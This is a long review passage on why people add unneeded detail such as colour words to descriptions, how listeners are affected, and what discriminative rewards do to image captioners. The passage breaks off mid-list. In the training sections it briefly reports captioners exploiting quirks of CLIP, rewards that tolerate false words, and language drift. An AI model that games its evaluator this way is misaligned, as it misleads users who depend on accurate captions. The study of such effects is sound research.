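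Before this, the program had measured how well each participant could tell the stimuli apart. It blended a wooden sound into a metallic one in ten steps, and blue into green or yellow into orange in fifty steps, to find where the participant's labels became unreliable. This gave each participant an easy and a hard version of both properties. The procedure failed for 43 of the 120 recruits, and the team excluded five more for poor accuracy, leaving 72 people and 2,785 trials.

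The published regression gives these rates of overinformative descriptions for a participant with an average tendency to add detail:

| Needed property | Unneeded property | Adds unneeded material | Adds unneeded colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to tell apart | Easy | 25% | 58% |
| Easy | Easy | 11% | 34% |
| Easy | Hard | 10% | 31% |

People added the most unneeded detail when the needed property was hard to make out and the unneeded one was easy. If the bat's material was enough to identify it but the sound was ambiguous, they tended to give the colour as well. They also tended to add the material when the needed colour was ambiguous, so this isn't just a habit with colour words.

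But colour still had an advantage. In the regression, which assumes the advantage is the same in all three conditions, the odds of adding unneeded colour were about four times the odds of adding unneeded material. Differences in how easily this group could tell the stimuli apart can't explain this, because the program had matched the stimuli for each person. Giles and colleagues suggest that speakers have learned to rely on colour because it works in so many situations, or that colour is relevant to more of what English speakers talk about. They also acknowledge that participants, who saw the colours but heard the materials, may have thought visible properties were more useful to Ralph.

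### Why speakers do it

Pechmann attributed unneeded colours to incremental planning. A speaker notices the colour at once and begins to say it before working out which property sets the target apart. By the time the speaker realises that "small" would do, "blue" is already part of the description. Starting early may well contribute in live speech, but it can't be necessary, because two groups who had time to look first still added plenty of unneeded colours. Players in the chat game could edit a message before sending it, and the people at the bat factory had seen every bat before they learned which one to describe.

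Robert Dale and Ehud Reiter built a related idea into a program in 1995. Dale's earlier programs had aimed for minimal descriptions, so they never included the extra colours that people mention. The 1995 incremental algorithm goes through the properties in a fixed order, with colour ahead of size, and includes each one that rules out at least one remaining distractor. With the three pins from the earlier sections, it describes the small blue pin by including "blue", which rules out the red pin, and then "small", which rules out the big blue one. For the big red pin, it stops after "red", which rules out both of the others.

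The algorithm gets the direction of the asymmetry right but exaggerates it. In those two scenes it would always add an unneeded colour and never an unneeded size, whereas people sometimes add either. One red pin among four distractors also has the same effect on the algorithm as three, while people add colour more often as the proportion of red pins rises. Nothing in the algorithm distinguishes a blue banana from a yellow one.

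Van Gompel and colleagues propose a model called PRO (probabilistic referential overspecification), in which the speaker begins with a property that identifies the target by itself. If there are several, the speaker chooses between them according to how much speakers generally prefer each one. The speaker then sometimes adds another property, with a probability that depends on the preference for that property and on the speaker's eagerness to overspecify. PRO fitted the results of their three experiments better than the other models they tried. But neither preference nor eagerness changes with the distractors, and Degen and colleagues argue that PRO therefore doesn't readily explain the effects of scene variation and typicality.

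Another explanation is salience, the idea that speakers mention whatever catches their attention. Westerbeek and colleagues favour a version in which a blue pepper stands out because it conflicts with what the speaker knows about peppers. This fits their results well, and salience can probably explain the effects of clutter and variation too, since a colour is more noticeable among different colours. The bat experiment is harder to explain this way. In the top two rows of the table, the unneeded property is equally easy to notice, and only the needed one changes. A speaker who mentioned every noticeable property would overinform equally often in both cases, but people did so about twice as often when the needed property was hard to make out.

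There is also some evidence that people give more detail when more is at stake. In *Overspecification in written instruction*, Arts, Maes and colleagues (2011) found that writers overspecified more when the task was more important, especially with details that help a reader identify the object. If noticing a property were enough to make people mention it, the importance of the task shouldn't matter.

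Both findings suggest that the extra words are related to the listener. One proposal is that they help with visual search. A listener who hears "the small pin" has to compare sizes, but one who hears "the small blue pin" can ignore everything that isn't blue. Paula Rubio-Fernandez argued in *How Redundant Are Redundant Color Adjectives?* (2016) that this is why unneeded colour words can be efficient, and therefore cooperative. If she is right, speakers should add colour more often when there is more to search through and less often when everything is the same colour. Experiments that Giles and colleagues review match both predictions. For example, speakers used more colour words for displays of nine objects than for displays of two.

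Word order provides another test, because an English adjective comes before the noun and can direct the listener's search early, while a Spanish colour word normally comes after it. English speakers do add unneeded colour words more often than Spanish speakers looking at the same displays. Salience alone wouldn't predict this difference, but incremental planning might, since English speakers have to decide about the adjective sooner.

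The remaining explanation comes from the RSA model of Degen and colleagues, in which speakers add a second word to make up for the unreliability of the first. The model predicts the colour-size asymmetry, the effect of varied scenes, and people's tendency to specify that a banana is blue, because "banana" alone describes a blue one poorly. No other explanation here covers so many of the results with one mechanism. In the experiment with pins and similar objects, the team estimated the reliability of colour and size words from the same messages the model was meant to explain, which makes its good fit less impressive. The food experiment was a stricter test because separate participants supplied the typicality ratings, though the best version of the model still needed some fitted values.

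The bat experiment supports both listener-based explanations but can't distinguish between them. People may want to include at least one property that is easy to find, as the search explanation holds, or they may add a second property as insurance when the first is unreliable. If speakers consider only the scene in front of them, neither motive explains why colour kept an advantage after the matching. A learned habit could explain it. Speakers for whom colour has usually worked may include it without considering whether this listener needs it, and doing so can still help the listener.

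A captioner trained against randomly drawn distractors may habitually mention colour even when it doesn't help identification. If people have the same habit, an occasional useless colour word is weak evidence that a reward has made a model less cooperative than a person.

### What this means for judging a model

People add colour so often that the shortest sufficient description is too strict a standard for a cooperative speaker. Counting surplus words doesn't work either, because it treats every unneeded adjective as equally excessive. A captioner that produced "the small blue pin" where "the small pin" was enough would be doing what people usually do, but people rarely add an unneeded size word, as in "the big red pin" where "the red pin" was enough.

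A comparison between people and a model therefore has to look at which details each adds. If discriminative training made a captioner mention colour more often, but mainly in scenes with varied colours or for unusually coloured objects, its descriptions would be longer but also closer to human ones. If it instead mentioned colour, size and material at the same high rate everywhere, even among pins that were all blue, it would be saying more than people do.

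People can also say too little, such as when they wrote "banana" even though two bananas were in view. A captioner that added "yellow" there would be more explicit than many people, but not overinformative, because the listener needs the word to tell which banana is meant.

These experiments mostly concern one extra adjective, so they suggest that adding an unnecessary "blue" is normal, but not that a cooperative speaker would go on to describe a man's trousers, his position and what he is doing with his hand. They also show tendencies that few speakers follow strictly. In the second experiment by Westerbeek and colleagues, no speaker mentioned colour more often for normally coloured objects than for oddly coloured ones, but only three of the 31 mentioned it for every oddly coloured object and never for a normal one. One unnecessary colour word in one caption therefore doesn't show that a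 model adds more than people would. Showing that would take many captions, across scenes where people tend to add colour and scenes where they don't.

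## What extra detail does to listeners

Degen and colleagues argue that unneeded colour words are useful to listeners, but they mainly studied what speakers say. In some experiments with listeners, an unneeded word helps people find the target sooner, and in others it slows them down. Much of this difference seems to come from when the word arrives and what kind of detail it adds.

### Before or after seeing the objects

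In *Overspecification and incremental referential processing*, Fukumura and Carminati (2021) had four groups of 48 people listen to instructions such as "Click on the spotty bow" and choose an object with a mouse. For two of the groups, the pattern was enough to identify the object, but half of the instructions also gave its colour ("spotty green bow"). One of these groups could see the objects while listening. The other heard the whole instruction in front of a blank screen and saw the objects a second later. The remaining two groups did the same with instructions in which the colour was enough ("green bow") and half also gave the pattern ("green spotty bow").

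| Sufficient description | Added word | Objects visible while listening | Objects shown afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| "spotty bow" | "green" | 2019 → 2211 ms (192 slower) | 1502 → 1196 ms (306 faster) |
| "green bow" | "spotty" | 1619 → 2020 ms (401 slower) | 1041 → 1079 ms (38 slower) |

People can find a colour faster than a pattern. If they already know the bow is green when the objects appear, they can ignore everything that isn't green and check the rest for spots. This saved time even when another bow was also green. But people who are looking at the bows while they listen start searching for spots as soon as they hear "spotty". When only one bow was green, hearing "green" made them look at that bow more, but they still clicked later than people who hadn't heard the word.

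Adding "spotty" slowed people down by 401 milliseconds, but by only 38 milliseconds when they heard it in advance. Most of the longer delay was therefore probably time spent listening to a longer phrase. The remaining 38 milliseconds suggests that people check a detail even when they don't need it.

The 306 milliseconds that "green" saved don't account for the time it takes to hear the word. Adjectives lasted 387 milliseconds on average in recordings that another team used, so an extra word could take longer to say than it saves. The extra word is most likely to be worthwhile if the listener has time before the search begins, or if the search is long.

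The same caution applies to written descriptions. In *Overspecification facilitates object identification*, Arts, Maes and colleagues (2011) had 56 Dutch students read a description, then press a key to see four buttons, one in each corner of a panel. The students pressed the key again once they had found the right button and memorised the number under it. The team measured only how long the students looked at the panel.

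| Sufficient description | Longer description | Time to find the button | Reliable difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the round button" | "the large round button" | 1214 → 1242 ms | No |
| "the round button" | "the large round white button" | 1214 → 1156 ms | Yes, faster |
| "the round button" | "the round button on the left" | 1214 → 1174 ms | No |
| "the round button" | "the round button at the top" | 1214 → 1119 ms | Yes, faster |
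| "the button at the top left" | "the round button at the top left" | 1073 → 1030 ms | No |
| "the button at the top left" | "the large button at the top left" | 1073 → 1158 ms | Yes, slower |

Despite the paper's title, extra detail made no difference overall. Across all 27 kinds of description, sufficient ones averaged 1132 milliseconds and longer ones averaged 1142. Arts and colleagues suggest that a full set of properties helps because the reader can form a complete mental image, and that "at the top" helps because it halves the area to search. "On the left" halves it too, but people generally find left and right harder to process than up and down. Size is at a disadvantage because readers have to compare the button with the others to judge it.

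The words "large" and "white" helped the students find the button only 58 milliseconds sooner once they saw the panel. Reading two more words would normally take several times that long, so the students probably didn't finish the whole task sooner.

### When a surplus phrase misleads

The best-known evidence that extra detail can hinder listeners comes from Engelhardt, Bailey and Ferreira (2006), in *Do speakers and listeners observe the Gricean Maxim of Quantity?* The researchers tracked the eyes of 20 students moving real objects around a table. The table held only one apple, which sat on a towel, along with an empty towel and an empty box. After "Put the apple on the towel in the box", students looked at the empty towel, and their eyes reached the box about 300 milliseconds later than after "Put the apple in the box". They still almost always moved the apple to the right place.

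This is partly because "on the towel" can sound like a destination. Engelhardt and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Michael Tanenhaus and others in which people looked at the empty towel in 55% of trials with the same wording. They almost never did so after "Put the apple that's on the towel in the box", which is just as redundant. But redundancy also contributed. When there were two apples and people needed the phrase to choose between them, they looked at the empty towel in only 15% of trials. Listeners who don't need a phrase to identify the apple may look for another use for it, much as Grice feared.

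A separate group of 22 students rated these instructions from 1 to 5. When the apple moved from the towel to the box, the short instruction scored 4.91 and the longer one 4.30, a statistically reliable difference. Engelhardt and colleagues still concluded that listeners judge overinformative instructions to be no worse than concise ones, because the difference wasn't significant in a follow-up. That conclusion seems too strong for a small experiment in which the shorter instructions again had higher average scores.

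Davies and Katsos (2013), in *Are speakers and listeners ‘only moderately Gricean’?*, found that listeners penalise overinformative descriptions once experimenters remove factors that favour redundancy. The team they were responding to replied in *Are listeners ‘fully’ Gricean?* that it had never meant to claim that people are completely insensitive to Grice's maxim, so the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest.

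Unnecessary adjectives can slow listeners down. In *Over-specified referring expressions impair comprehension*, Engelhardt, Demiral and Ferreira (2011) showed 14 students two shapes and played an instruction such as "look to the red star". The students pressed a key to show which side the star was on. They needed the adjective if both shapes were stars, but not if the other shape was a square. Students responded 86 milliseconds later with an unnecessary colour word and 156 milliseconds later with an unnecessary size word, though they were right about 99% of the time. Recordings of their brain activity also showed a stronger N400 when the adjective was unnecessary. People have the same response to words that fit poorly with what came before.

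Part of this difference arose because needed adjectives were unusually easy to predict. A listener who sees two stars that differ only in colour can expect a colour word. When the team used pairs that differed in both colour and size as the comparison, the delay from a surplus word fell to 43 milliseconds for colour and 100 for size. Students may also have learned during the experiment not to expect surplus adjectives, since 160 of the 240 displays with two different shapes came with an instruction that had no adjective, such as "look to the star".

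A bigger problem, which Fukumura and Carminati point out in several earlier studies, is that the experiment didn't compare a long description with a short one. It shows that people process "red" more slowly when they don't need it, but not that they would have found the star sooner without it.

Some of the evidence in favour of redundancy has a similar weakness. Fukumura and Carminati discuss a 2019 eye-tracking experiment by Elli Tourtouri and colleagues, in which people heard instructions such as "Find the blue ball". They looked at the target more when it was the only ball, which made "blue" redundant, than when there were two. But people can easily find a lone ball from the word "ball", so the colour word may not be why they looked at it more.

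Studies of brain activity have also produced conflicting results. *ERP indices of situated reference in visual contexts* reports that extra information makes comprehension easier, the opposite of what Engelhardt and colleagues found. Tourtouri, Delogu and Crocker (2021), in *Rational Redundancy in Referring Expressions*, call the earlier evidence inconclusive.

### What an unneeded adjective implies

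If someone asks for "the tall glass", the listener will probably expect a shorter one nearby, because otherwise "the glass" would do. Psycholinguists call this contrastive inference. Julie Sedivy and colleagues showed in 1999 that people can make this inference before the speaker has finished the phrase.

McGee, Du and colleagues, in *Multimodal Pragmatic Inference in Vision-Language Transformers*, give the example of a table that holds two plates, one big and one small, along with a big box and a small ball. When the listener hears "Click on the big…", the inference goes as follows:

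1. The speaker could mean the big plate or the big box.
2. A cooperative speaker mentions size only when the listener needs it.
3. "The box" would be enough to identify the box, but "the plate" would fit two objects.
4. The speaker therefore probably means the big plate, and the listener looks at it before hearing the noun.

If the next word is "box", the adjective has sent the listener to the wrong object.

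How strongly the listener should draw this conclusion depends on how often speakers add unneeded adjectives. Suppose the plate and the box are equally likely targets, and the speaker always says "big" for the plate but says it for the box only with probability $r$. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the speaker means the plate after saying "big" is

$$P(\text{plate} \mid \text{"big"}) = \frac{1}{1+r}$$

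At the 7% rate that van Gompel's team found for unneeded size words, the probability would be 93%. If the objects differed in colour, the 79% rate for unneeded colour words would lower it to 56%, barely better than a guess. Listeners should therefore strongly expect a contrasting object when they hear a size word, but hardly expect one when they hear a colour word.

The evidence mostly fits this. Fukumura and Carminati describe an earlier reading experiment by Fukumura and van Gompel, in which "the small towel" slowed readers down when there was only one towel, but "the white towel" didn't. The researchers proposed that "small" implies a larger towel, which readers then can't find. Sedivy and colleagues did find a contrastive effect with colour words, but their participants had just followed an instruction such as "Touch the pink comb". Fukumura and Carminati suspect that this instruction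 had already made the participants think of colour as a way to tell two combs apart.

Listeners also adjust to the speaker. Grodner and Sedivy (2011), in *The Effect of Speaker-Specific Information on Pragmatic Inferences*, told some participants that the speaker had an impairment affecting language and social skills, and these participants also heard the speaker use adjectives needlessly. Their contrastive inference weakened. Ryskin, Kurumada and Brown-Schmidt (2019), in *Information Integration in Modulation of Pragmatic Inferences During Online Language Comprehension*, found that hearing enough unneeded size words can weaken the inference even when listeners are told nothing about the speaker. In the formula, this means that $r$ rises towards 1 and the probability falls towards one half.

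People who regularly use a wordy captioner would presumably make the same adjustment and stop expecting a short glass every time a caption mentions a tall one. The extra adjectives would then mislead them less, but they would also learn less from an adjective that marks a real contrast. New users would be more likely to infer a contrast that isn't there. Someone who can't see the picture might never discover the mistake, whereas the people in these experiments could see that there was only one towel.

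A discriminative reward may not prevent this, because listener models don't necessarily draw the inference as people do. McGee and colleagues tested two vision-language models, LLaVA and InstructBLIP, on 60 sets of pictures. When a picture contained a big and a small version of the same object, the models gave the word "big" about 1.5 and 1.2 times the probability they gave it otherwise. This effect is in the same direction as in people, but weak. The models' predictions of the next noun seemed more human at first, but further tests suggested that the models were partly just predicting the name of whichever object appeared most often.

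### Which details are worth adding

In most of these experiments, people could find the target in a second or two with any sufficient description, so extra detail could save little time. It can save more in a long document, where searching takes longer. *Making Referents Easy to Identify* (Paraboni, van Deemter and Masthoff, 2007) gives examples such as a reader in Section 3 who sees a reference to "picture 3 in Part A". If the only such picture in the document is in Section 2, the reader will probably look in Part A of Section 3 first and find nothing. Adding "of Section 2" avoids the wasted search, even though the original description already fit only one picture.

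Paraboni and colleagues asked 15 academics to choose between short and long references as if they were writing the document. They chose the longer reference every time a reader might search the wrong part, and in 93% of cases where a reader might not know where to start. When neither problem was likely, they had no clear preference. Writers' judgments about what readers need are weaker evidence than watching readers search. But the reasoning is sound, because going to the wrong part of a document can take far longer than reading three more words.

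Extra detail is most likely to help if it narrows the search early. Colour often does this, as does a location that tells the listener where to look. A detail that the listener can check at a glance, such as the shape of a button when they already know which corner it is in, seems mostly harmless. Size and pattern are more likely to slow the listener down because they take longer to check, and mentioning size can also imply a comparison with another object when there is none. Even a helpful kind of detail will cause a delay if it comes after the listener has found the target.

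The first section's description of the man in the pink shirt includes several of these kinds of detail. His place on the far right would probably help a reader find him in a crowded photograph. His gray pants might help if few other people are wearing gray. The hand raised to his chin would probably be slow to check.

The delays in these experiments are small, and accuracy stayed high wherever the researchers reported it. A delay of a fifth of a second matters to someone following driving directions but hardly to someone browsing photographs. But most of the experiments added only a word or two, while the vision-language model that Wright and Suhr started with used 12 more words per object than people did. If each extra word delayed the listener by as much as "green" or "spotty" did when the objects were already visible, 12 would add two to five seconds. This is a rough extrapolation, since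 people might stop listening once they had found the object.

### Readers who cannot see the picture

Blind and low-vision people often hear image descriptions through a screen reader, software that reads a page aloud. Extra words take up their time too, but they are seldom trying to pick one picture out of a set. They may want to know what a product looks like, follow a news story or understand a joke a friend posted.

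Stangl, Morris and Gurari (2020), in *"Person, Shoes, Tree. Is the Person Naked?"*, interviewed 28 blind and low-vision people about images from seven kinds of source, including news sites, online shops, social networks and dating sites. What they wanted from a description depended on where they found the image. In a follow-up, *Going Beyond One-Size-Fits-All Image Descriptions* (2021), Stangl and colleagues interviewed 28 people and varied the reader's goal as well as the source. They argue that descriptions should depend on both. For example, if a photograph shows a woman in a jacket, a clothes shopper may want to know about the fabric and buttons, while someone reading the news may only want to know who she is and what she is doing.

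What people say they want in interviews may differ from what they find useful in practice. In *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility*, Kreiss, Bennett and colleagues (2022) therefore had blind and low-vision people rate actual descriptions. The participants valued information relevant to the surrounding text. Automatic scores that consider only the image and its description, including one based on CLIP, couldn't measure that relevance. A captioner whose reward comes from CLIP alone has the same limitation, because the reward is the same whichever page the picture appears on.

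Mohanbabu and Pavel (2024), in *Context-Aware Image Descriptions for Web Accessibility*, built a browser extension that gives the vision-language model GPT-4V the text of the page along with the image. Twelve blind and low-vision people compared its descriptions with ones GPT-4V generated from the image alone. They often preferred the descriptions that used the page text, and rated them higher for quality and relevance. The sample is small, but the result agrees with the interviews.

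These studies don't support a general preference for short descriptions or for long ones. Kapur and colleagues found that people prefer specific descriptions to merely long ones, but their participants could see the pictures, so they didn't depend on the words to know what was there. A specific description may also leave out something a blind reader needs. A blind pedestrian at a crossing has to know the colour of the traffic light, even if it doesn't help to identify the picture.

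## What happens when models are trained with a discriminative reward

Developers have applied discriminative rewards to very different starting models. Networks that started with no language developed messages far longer than necessary. Captioners that wrote short, vague sentences became more specific, and their captions stayed about the same length in the studies that reported length. Models that already wrote too much usually ended up writing less. The rewards were similar, so they can't explain the different results by themselves.

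### Networks that start without a language

In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019) had two small neural networks invent a code. In each round, the speaker network received one of 1,000 targets, which were arbitrary labels with nothing to describe. It sent a string of up to 30 symbols, including a final end marker, and the listener network guessed the target from the string. Some targets came up much more often than others, as some words do in ordinary language, and the most frequent target accounted for 13% of rounds.

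Both networks learned from the log probability that the listener assigned to the correct target. For the speaker, this is the informativeness term of the RSA model, without the utterance cost.

When the alphabet had 40 symbols, including the end marker, three symbols per message would have been enough to give every target its own message. The code with the shortest average length, which gives the most frequent targets the shortest messages, averages 2.3 symbols. The networks' messages averaged 29.4 symbols, almost the maximum, and the most frequent targets had the longest ones. Human languages show the opposite pattern. The 1,000 most common English words average 3.7 letters when weighted by frequency.

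Before training, the speaker network chose symbols at random, so a message ended whenever the end marker happened to come up. With an alphabet of only five symbols, these random messages averaged 7.6 symbols, and training lengthened them to 27.

Chaabouni and colleagues traced the extra length to the listener. They gave several codes to untrained listener networks and measured how far apart the networks' internal responses to different messages were. Responses to the long messages were farther apart than responses to English words or to the most economical code, which presumably made the long messages easier to learn. The speaker was not penalized for sending more symbols. The team cites an experiment by Jasmeen Kanwal and others in which human players also preferred longer messages when length took no extra effort, so people may do the same.

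The messages were full of repetition, and often contained the same symbol several times in a row. This is closer to verbosity than to extra detail, because a unique message of three symbols would have ruled out every other target. But the redundancy was useful to this particular listener.

The team then subtracted a penalty from the score for each symbol. With the 40-symbol alphabet and a penalty of 0.5, the average message length fell from 29.4 symbols to 7.2, and frequent targets now had the shortest messages. In a game with 1,000 symbols, a penalty of 1 brought the messages close to the most economical code. But even moderate penalties slowed learning and made more runs fail, and with penalties above 1 the networks never learned to communicate. This is probably because the listener can't interpret any messages at the start, so the speaker can reliably improve its score only by sending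 fewer symbols.

These networks show what a discriminative reward permits when nothing else shapes the messages. A captioner, by contrast, starts with strong patterns learned from human language, and a frozen listener such as CLIP already associates the captioner's words with meanings.

### Captioners that start out vague

The captioners of the late 2010s tended to give similar pictures the same stock sentence. In 2018, Liu and colleagues tried to correct this with a self-retrieval reward, which depends on how well a separate model can find the picture from its own caption. They added it to an existing reward called CIDEr, which measures how closely the wording of a caption matches several human captions of the same picture. The retrieval part was

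$$R_{\text{ret}} = -\max(0,\; m - s_t + s_d)$$

where $s_t$ is the caption's matching score for the target, $s_d$ is its score for the best-matching distractor and $m$ is a fixed margin. Once the target leads by the margin, the reward is zero and can't rise any further. Unlike the log probability that Dessì and colleagues later used, this reward gives a definite point at which more detail stops paying.

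The retrieval model ranked the right picture first for 33.0% of the new captions, compared with 27.5% for a captioner trained on CIDEr alone. The share of captions used for only one picture rose from 62% to 72%. Some of this gain may have come from extra unlabelled photographs, which only the new captioner was trained on. The new captioner mentioned "red flowers" and a "white vase" for one of the vases of flowers that had previously shared a caption.

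Pushing harder for distinctiveness didn't always help. Quadrupling the weight on retrieval lowered the CIDEr score from 117.1 to 113.7, though that was still above the 112.7 of the captioner without the retrieval reward. Taking distractors only from the 100 most similar unlabelled pictures also lowered the score, to 114.1. Liu and colleagues point out that a good caption often fits several of the most similar pictures, so the reward can penalize it.

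Few of these early experiments reported caption length, but Honda, Watanabe and Matsumoto (2022) give it for several captioners in *Switching to Discriminative Image Captioning by Relieving a Bottleneck of Reinforcement Learning*. An ordinary captioner averaged 9.3 words per caption, and a retrieval model ranked the right picture first for 16.3% of its captions. A captioner trained with the discriminability reward of Luo and colleagues also averaged 9.3 words, but the retrieval model ranked the right picture first for 21.6% of its captions. The 21.6% figure comes from an earlier paper, so the comparison is approximate. Two other rewards, which favour distinctive wording without using a listener model, changed the average length by at most 0.3 words.

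A caption can become more specific without becoming longer if a precise word replaces a general one. In one example, an ordinary captioner gave four pictures the same sentence because it never used words such as "docked" and "tied". Honda and colleagues used no discriminative reward and retrained only the part of the captioner that chooses words, so that it used rare words more often. The number of different words in its test captions rose from 445 to 1,102, and retrieval success rose from 16.3% to 21.1%, with captions averaging 9.4 words.

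However, Luo and colleagues, like Liu and colleagues, also rewarded similarity to human captions. Those captions are short, so this part of the reward probably kept the system's sentences short too. The constant length therefore doesn't show what a discriminative reward would do alone.

Dessì and colleagues used the discriminative reward alone, with CLIP as the frozen listener and 99 random distractors. Their main captioner, ClipCap, was built on GPT-2, a small language model by current standards. One version had already been trained on COCO, which contains photographs that people captioned for research, and the other on Conceptual Captions, which contains web images and their accompanying text. The table shows how often CLIP picked the correct test picture out of 100, along with the captions' CIDEr scores.

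| Captions used for training and testing | CLIP's success before → after | CLIP's success with human captions | CIDEr before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 74.2% → 84.8% | 76.3% | 108.6 → 105.4 |
| Conceptual Captions | 82.5% → 94.4% | 81.6% | 87.2 → 55.3 |

The trained captions resembled the human ones less, especially for web images. But much of the web text described its picture poorly, so moving away from it was often an improvement. On COCO photographs, training raised the CIDEr score of the captioner in the second row from 37.0 to 53.2. It had moved from the style of web captions towards plain description without seeing any new captions.

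BLIP, a stronger captioner, changed less. On a third collection of photographs, CLIP's success rate with BLIP's captions rose from 75.1% to 80.8%, and the captions became slightly more similar to human ones.

Dessì and colleagues give no average caption lengths, even in their appendices. They chose the 40-token limit after noticing that most captions were much shorter, so it probably cut off few of them. Their vocabulary analysis shows what kind of detail became more common. The adjectives most characteristic of the trained captions included "red", "green", "blue", "black" and "pink", while those most characteristic of the human web captions included "new", "other", "small" and "big".

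This shift resembles people's preference for colour in reference games, but it doesn't show that the colour words were unnecessary. The team counted words across the whole test set and didn't check whether each colour word helped to rule out a distractor. The word "red" would often rule out many of 99 random photographs.

### Whether the new captions helped people

Dessì and colleagues also tested the captions on people, which few experiments of this kind have done. They made 500 sets of ten web images, each with a target and nine images that CLIP judged similar to it, and left out near-duplicates. Online participants read a caption and clicked on the image that matched it best, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. They chose correctly 36.2% of the time with captions from the starting model, 47.6% with captions from the trained one, and 42.8% with the original human captions.

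The improvement over the starting model is unlikely to be due to chance. The lead over human captions is less certain. If each percentage comes from 500 independent answers, the margin of error on the difference is about six percentage points, larger than the observed gap of 4.8. The people who wrote the web captions also weren't trying to distinguish their pictures from nine similar ones. A fair comparison with a cooperative speaker would need captions from people who could see the alternatives, or at least knew what the captions were for.

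Even so, people used the detail added by a discriminative reward to choose more accurately, which counts against the idea that such detail mainly burdens the reader. The experiment had no time limit and the team didn't report response times, so people may still have taken longer to use the captions.

One of the trained captions helped a participant find the right picture despite containing a mistake. It described a cartoon avatar as a bird, which it wasn't, but also mentioned its pink nose. That detail was enough to identify the picture, while the human caption hadn't been. Training can reward captions like this because the reward depends on whether the listener picks the right picture, not on whether every word is true. Someone who could see all ten pictures could ignore the mistake, but a blind reader would have believed that the picture showed a bird.

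It is also unclear how much the distractors contributed to these results. In a preliminary test, a captioner rewarded only for a high CLIP score on the target, without any comparison, reached 85.2% retrieval accuracy, against 86.2% with the discriminative reward. This small difference is unsurprising if CLIP's scores had a narrow range, as the formula in the RSA section suggests they may have. The log probability would then be roughly the target's score minus the average score of all the candidates, plus a constant. With random distractors, a caption that fits the target better will usually improve both rewards.

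Making ten of the 99 distractors similar to the target picture during training barely raised retrieval accuracy on COCO, from 84.8% to 85.2%, and lowered the CIDEr score from 105.4 to 98.7. On web images, retrieval accuracy fell slightly. The team suspects that the harder distractors led the captioner to exploit quirks of CLIP.

### A captioner that starts out exhaustive

Tsvilodub and Franke (2023), in *Evaluating Pragmatic Abilities of Image Captioners on A3DS*, measured overinformativeness directly, using computer-generated pictures of a single object in a room. The pictures vary in only six features: the object's shape, colour, size and position relative to the background, and the colours of the wall and floor. A program can therefore check which features a caption mentions and which of them distinguish the target picture from the distractor.

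The starting model had learned from captions that mentioned all six features. The team then trained it in the two-picture game that Lazaridou and colleagues used, which rewards the speaker only when the listener picks the correct picture. The listener learned alongside the speaker.

Suppose a caption mentions $k$ features, of which $c$ distinguish the target, and the two pictures differ in $z$ features altogether. The main measures are:

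- **Discriminativity** is 1 if $c$ is at least 1, and 0 otherwise. It records whether the caption mentions anything that sets the target apart.
- **Contrastive efficiency** is $1-\frac{c-1}{k-1}$, or 1 if the caption mentions a single distinguishing feature and nothing else. It falls when a caption gives several distinguishing features where one would do, and applies only to captions that give at least one.
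- **Relevance** is $1-\frac{k-c}{6-z}$. It falls as the caption mentions more of the features that the two pictures share.
- **Optimal discriminativity** is 1 if the caption mentions exactly one distinguishing feature, and 0 otherwise.

In one pair of pictures, the target contains a tiny red ball and the distractor a purple one, and everything else is the same. The measures then give the following scores:

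| Description | Discriminativity | Contrastive efficiency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six features | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "A tiny red ball" | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| "A ball on green floor" | 0 | Does not apply | 0.6 |

Efficiency alone would not reveal the surplus detail in the exhaustive caption, because only one of the caption's features distinguishes the target. Relevance does, but it is the same for the last two descriptions, although only one of them identifies the target.

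Training made the captions much less overinformative. The average number of features per caption fell from 5.9 to about 3, though one can be enough. In test pairs that shared at least one feature, relevance rose from 0.15 to 0.67 and efficiency from 0.20 to 0.88. The captions also became more accurate, with false features falling from 0.72 to 0.14 per caption.

But the model also dropped details that the listener needed. These are the results for the model trained on random pairs:

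| Features shared by the test pictures | Features mentioned, before → after | Captions with a distinguishing feature, before → after | Listener's accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 5.88 → 2.94 | 99.9% → 82.2% | 91.9% |
| At least two | 5.87 → 2.95 | 99.7% → 57.6% | 88.7% |
| At least three | 5.88 → 2.96 | 98.4% → 52.7% | 86.2% |

The number of features in the captions hardly changed as the pictures became more alike. A cooperative speaker would have adjusted the description to the distractor, but this model seems to have used about three features regardless. When the two objects had the same shape, colour and size, only 8.7% of its captions mentioned something that differed between them.

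The listener was right more often than these captions should have allowed. In the bottom row, even if it was right every time a caption gave a distinguishing feature, it must also have been right at least 71% of the time when a caption gave none, compared with 50% for guessing. The most likely explanation is language drift, meaning that the two networks had developed signals that the program missed because it checked only for ordinary meanings.

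Tsvilodub and Franke leave this open, and part of the gap may have other explanations. Calling a red ball orange would count as false but might still help the listener reject a purple one. The check is also strict about wording. For example, if the wall and floor are both green, a caption gets credit for "green" only if it attaches the word to the right noun.

Some of the captions were poor English. The trained model described the tiny red ball as "A tiny red ball green near the floor in green of", and repeated the last word several times. This caption counts as discriminative because it contains "red". A person could probably identify the ball from it too, but it doesn't seem more considerate to a reader than the full sentence it replaced.

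The garbling might also explain which features the model kept. It mostly kept the object's shape, colour and size and dropped the background, which Tsvilodub and Franke compare to human preferences. People favour colour, but they seldom mention size when it isn't needed. The training captions usually began with the object, so a model whose sentences broke down halfway through would keep the same features. Tsvilodub and Franke also mention sentence structure as a possible cause.

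Training on pairs that shared at least three features produced slightly longer descriptions, with 3.1 features per caption instead of 2.9. The RSA model predicts an increase for harder distractors, but this one is tiny compared with the drop from 5.9.

### Picking a time series out of a line-up

These captioners are small and old by current standards, but developers still use the idea. Jia, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Re3Cap*, list self-retrieval among the rewards for today's large vision-language models. The most informative recent experiment on length describes graphs instead of photographs. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *LineupRL*, trained a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters to describe time series, such as a record of electricity demand. Each round of training works as follows:

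1. A program draws the series as a line chart with a few numbers on the axes, and the captioner writes eight descriptions of it.
2. The program picks three distractors, which are real series of the same length with a similar mean, spread, minimum and maximum.
3. A frozen language model with 14 billion parameters, the verifier, reads a description and the four series as lists of numbers, and says which series it describes. It does this four times, with the right answer in a different position each time.
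4. The reward is proportional to the number of correct answers. Training makes a description more probable if it earns more than the average of the other seven.

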